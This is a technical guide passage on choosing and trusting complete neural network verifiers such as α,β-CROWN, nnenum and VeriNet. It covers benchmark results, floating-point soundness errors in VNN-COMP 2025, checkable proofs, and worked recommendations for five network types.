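The competition shows how well the tools perform when their developers prepare them. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (Leiden University, 2025), instead tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as most users would run them. The study used 79 image classifiers from the research literature and 100 images for each. Every pixel could change by up to 0.012, and each query had a one-hour limit. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

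The next table gives the number of queries that each tool solved on the 50 plain ReLU networks.

| Verifier | Hardware | Digits (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10 (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | one processor core | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | one processor core | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | one processor core | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | one processor core | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | one processor core | 358 | 307 |
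| β-CROWN | graphics processor | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | graphics processor | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | graphics processor | 1,188 | 2,332 |

No tool was best on both CIFAR-10 and digit images. BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 queries but was the weakest of the three graphics-processor tools on digits. BaBSB, which splits inputs, was the best tool in the ACAS Xu study by Bunel and colleagues but solved only about one query in eight here.

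Weak tools solved some queries that stronger ones couldn't. BaBSB solved 23 digit queries that none of the other four CPU-based tools could. β-CROWN solved more digit queries than any other tool, but each of those was also solved by at least one of the other two GPU-based tools.

This suggests running several tools side by side, which researchers call a portfolio. König compared one tool running for an hour with two tools running for half an hour each. VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 digit queries, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 queries, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

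These gains of 1% and 5% are small, and König chose the pairs after seeing which tools did best. A portfolio is more useful for limiting the harm from a bad choice of tool. A user who picked one of the five CPU-based tools at random for the CIFAR-10 networks would have solved 508 queries on average, but only 76 if the pick was nnenum.

The CIFAR-10 column mostly measures how well the tools find counterexamples. The processor-based tools together solved 972 CIFAR-10 queries, but only 26 of these answers were proofs. On the digit images, they solved 1,913 queries, and 1,744 of the answers were proofs.

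The individual counts are partly out of date, because König selected tools that had ranked highly in the 2021 and 2022 competitions or that a common interface supported. Some failures also weren't caused by the algorithms. Most of the digit queries Neurify failed to solve came from networks whose input format it couldn't read. A user would have the same problem, so it is worth testing a tool on one easy query before planning a large study.

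### Wrong answers from complete verifiers

A complete verifier is guaranteed to be right only if its arithmetic is exact and its program has no bugs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when the computer adds from left to right and 1 when the large numbers cancel first. Different machines add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

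In 2025, this affected the competition itself. Some inputs violated a property on the machine where a tool had found them but not on the organisers' machine. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the violation by up to a millionth. In a message to participants, the VNN-COMP organisers pointed out that this only swapped fifth and sixth place. It changed the number of wrong answers much more:

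| Tool | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The strict check missed many errors. Each of the 50 queries in the SoundnessBench benchmark has a planted counterexample that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every query. NeuralSAT found them for 30 queries but reported 12 others as proved, and CORA found none and reported 18 queries as proved. The two tools earned points for their 30 false proofs under the strict check but lost points for them with the tolerance, and NeuralSAT's total on this benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500.

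Similarly, on CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of the 200 queries as proved, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. They must have contradicted each other on at least 19 queries, but both received full points under the strict check, and NNV came first on this benchmark. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and came last. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

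A tolerance can also cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong. PyRAT's two penalties were for queries on which its proofs had passed the strict check. If the counterexamples only came close to violating the property, PyRAT may have been right. In 2026, the organisers separated such near misses from clear violations (described in the first section).

α,β-CROWN's clean record is good evidence of reliability but not proof. Its developers designed SoundnessBench, so they knew better than anyone what it tests. When α,β-CROWN is the only tool to settle a query and reports a proof, no other tool has confirmed the answer. A second opinion is most useful if the second tool works differently. nnenum's star sets have less in common with α,β-CROWN than NeuralSAT's linear bounds do, so the same bug is less likely to affect both.

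A verifier that computes no bounds can wrongly report many properties as safe. SobolBox, which computes none, reported 816 of 1,080 properties as safe on a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 free inputs. Under the tolerant scoring, 403 of these answers were wrong. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but high confidence seems unjustified with 30 inputs.

### Proofs that another program can check

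If a separate program checks a proof in exact arithmetic, rounding errors in the search no longer matter. Suppose a verifier reaches a case with the constraints x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1.2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is a contradiction. Because of rounding, the verifier may multiply the second constraint by 0.9999999 instead of 1, so the sum becomes

0.0000001x ≤ −0.19999988.

If x lies between −10 and 10, the left side is never below −0.000001, so this is still a contradiction.

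However, few tools produce such proofs, and those that do solve fewer queries. Marabou 2.0 produced proofs for fewer than two thirds of its ACAS Xu benchmarks, while three competition tools solved every ACAS Xu query in 2025 without producing proofs. The competition organisers aim to make proofs compulsory in the long term.

A checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds its calculations. The simplest protection is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary. For example, to show that a motor command never exceeds 3, an engineer can prove that it never exceeds 2.999. This 0.001 margin is ten times the tolerance that the competition used in 2026, but networks with very large internal values may need a larger one.

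### Choosing a verifier step by step

1. Count the free inputs. The competition's overview lists 792 inputs for a benchmark on distorted digits, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed image, so presumably only 8 are free. A colour pixel usually counts as three. With up to about ten free inputs, try splitting inputs first. With hundreds, split neurons. In between, test both on a few queries.
2. Note the activation functions. For ReLU networks, all the tools above except SobolBox can provide proofs. For tanh, the choice is smaller, but a tool that supports the sigmoid function σ can also handle tanh, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. It is enough to double the weights and bias going into each neuron and adjust the next layer.
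3. Run an attack, compute quick bounds and count the unstable neurons. The attack may find a counterexample within seconds, and the bounds may already prove the property. If neither settles the query, the number of unstable neurons gives a rough idea of the work ahead. With a few dozen, a MILP solver can often finish. With hundreds, a tool that runs on a graphics processor is usually the better choice.
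4. Fix the property and the tolerance. Most current tools answer yes-or-no queries, so finding an output range takes repeated halving. If the real requirement is a limit, it is quicker to ask about the limit directly. It also helps to leave some margin, because queries close to the true maximum take longest.
5. Decide how much assurance the result needs. One tool is enough for comparing training methods. For a design decision, use two tools that work differently. If an error could injure someone, the proof should be one that a separate program can check, or at least the bounds should allow for rounding.

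The first step can reveal that the encoding has changed the problem. In the competition benchmark MetaRoom, a camera moves along or turns around a single axis, so the original problem has one free input. The benchmark instead lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently within the ranges that the movement produces. A proof still covers every camera position, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position can produce.

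The thresholds in these steps are rules of thumb. Tjeng and colleagues found that a network with more unstable neurons can still be faster to verify.

### A 6 × 250 tanh controller with two inputs

The best method is probably α,β-CROWN with input splitting. Cutting each input's interval into 1,000 parts gives a million boxes, which a graphics processor could bound in about 50 batches of 20,000. The actual number of boxes should be lower, because the tool only splits those it can't verify or refute. This recommendation is an inference, since none of the comparisons above timed α,β-CROWN on a network like this. The closest measurements come from stability proofs for systems with two state variables, where α,β-CROWN was at least 40 times as fast as dReal.

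The bounds will probably be too loose over six layers when the boxes are large. The number of boxes can also grow very quickly if a query is close to a tie. The fallback is dReal, with a tolerance chosen in advance. DeepGO was quick on a network of this shape in 2018, but without a verified Lipschitz constant its result is only a plausibility check.

An output range doesn't show whether the controller keeps its system safe, because that depends on both the controller and the system. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, tests tools that analyse the two together, as Sasaki and colleagues explain in their 2026 report. CORA and NNV can analyse these combined systems as well as single networks.

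### An ACAS Xu network

In 2025, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each solved all 186 standard queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. On the first query, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5, including about 6 seconds of start-up time. nnenum is a good first choice because it needs neither a graphics processor nor a commercial licence. Engineers who work in MATLAB can instead follow MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

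These queries have been public since 2017, so developers have had years to tune their tools to them. A new property on the same network could take longer to verify, particularly if it covers a wide region, as the cersyve results suggest. If it does, α,β-CROWN with clipping is the natural fallback.

Verifiers are usually fast enough for ACAS Xu now, but users may still need more assurance that the results are correct. For a collision-avoidance system, it would make sense to answer the query with a fast tool first and then try to obtain a checkable proof from Marabou. If Marabou runs out of time, the user can split the input region into smaller boxes and prove the property on each. Smaller boxes have fewer unstable neurons, so splitting should help, although this is an inference.

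### A small digit classifier with all 784 pixels free

The method is to run an adversarial attack first, then α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting. In König's study, β-CROWN settled 90% of the digit queries within an hour, on networks of different sizes and with pixel changes of up to 0.012. BaBSB, which splits the input instead, settled only 14%, so input splitting is a poor choice here.

The expected obstacle is the number of unstable neurons, which rises with the allowed pixel change. Counting them for a few images at several pixel changes is worthwhile before starting hundreds of runs. If the number rises sharply between 0.02 and 0.03, for example, most queries with larger pixel changes will probably time out.

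On a network with a few hundred neurons, the MILP option in α,β-CROWN may settle queries that the normal search leaves unresolved. A second tool can also help, since MN-BaB solved some digit queries in König's study that β-CROWN didn't. If the user can retrain the network, Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that certified training is likely to help more than either, though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

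### A very large image network with 8 free pixels

Ruan and colleagues recommended DeepGO for this kind of problem, but bound propagation can now prove such properties too. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 competition queries on VGGNet-16, the very large classifier from the first section, while nnenum solved 15 and PyRAT 14. So verifiers can handle a network of this size for some properties, but we have to infer that they could handle a query with exactly 8 free pixels.

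One reason is that a few pixels affect only a small part of a convolutional network's early layers. Suppose the first layer has 64 channels and each neuron looks at 3 × 3 pixels. Changing one pixel then affects neurons at 9 positions, so 8 pixels affect at most 8 × 9 × 64 = 4,608 neurons. On a 224 × 224 image, this layer has about 3.2 million neurons, and the verifier can treat the rest as constants. This advantage shrinks in later layers, where the affected area is larger.

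The main obstacles are memory and the width of the region. If the 8 pixels can take any value from black to white, the bounds may become too loose after many layers. The user can then split the inputs, but this is much less effective for colour pixels than for grey ones, because 8 colour pixels can mean 24 free inputs instead of 8.

For the same reason, DeepGO would be a poor fallback on colour images. With seven evaluations per input, it would need about 2 × 10²⁰ runs of the network for 24 inputs. It would be better to try nnenum first, and then a smaller range for each pixel. If no verifier finishes, it is still possible to search for counterexamples just by running the network. Finding none would be evidence of safety but not a proof.

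### A tanh network with hundreds of free inputs

This is the hardest of the five cases. The method is again α,β-CROWN, with GenBaB splitting the tanh neurons, but VeriNet is worth running alongside it. On six tanh networks that classify digits in König's study, VeriNet settled 556 of 600 queries and β-CROWN settled 319, even though VeriNet ran on a single processor core. The version of β-CROWN in that study may not have included GenBaB, so the gap could be smaller today.

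The tools proved almost nothing on photographs. On tanh networks trained on CIFAR-10, β-CROWN settled 497 of 600 queries, with 494 counterexamples and 3 proofs. VeriNet settled none. Most of the images had counterexamples, so no verifier could have proved the networks safe on them.

The likely obstacle is that the initial bounds are too loose for splitting to tighten them enough, as Shi and colleagues found on a 6 × 100 digit network. More computing time then helps little. The simplest fallback is to prove the property for smaller input changes, because this needs no new network. Retraining for robustness, or with ReLU instead of tanh, would probably make verification easier, although König's study didn't train matching networks to test this.

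Users can sometimes reduce the number of free inputs instead. The Stony Brook benchmark from the first section does this with an image generator. In the 2025 competition, every tool except NNV solved all of the benchmark's queries. Its networks use ReLU, so it is an inference that the approach would also work with tanh. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone has to check separately that these resemble those the camera will capture.
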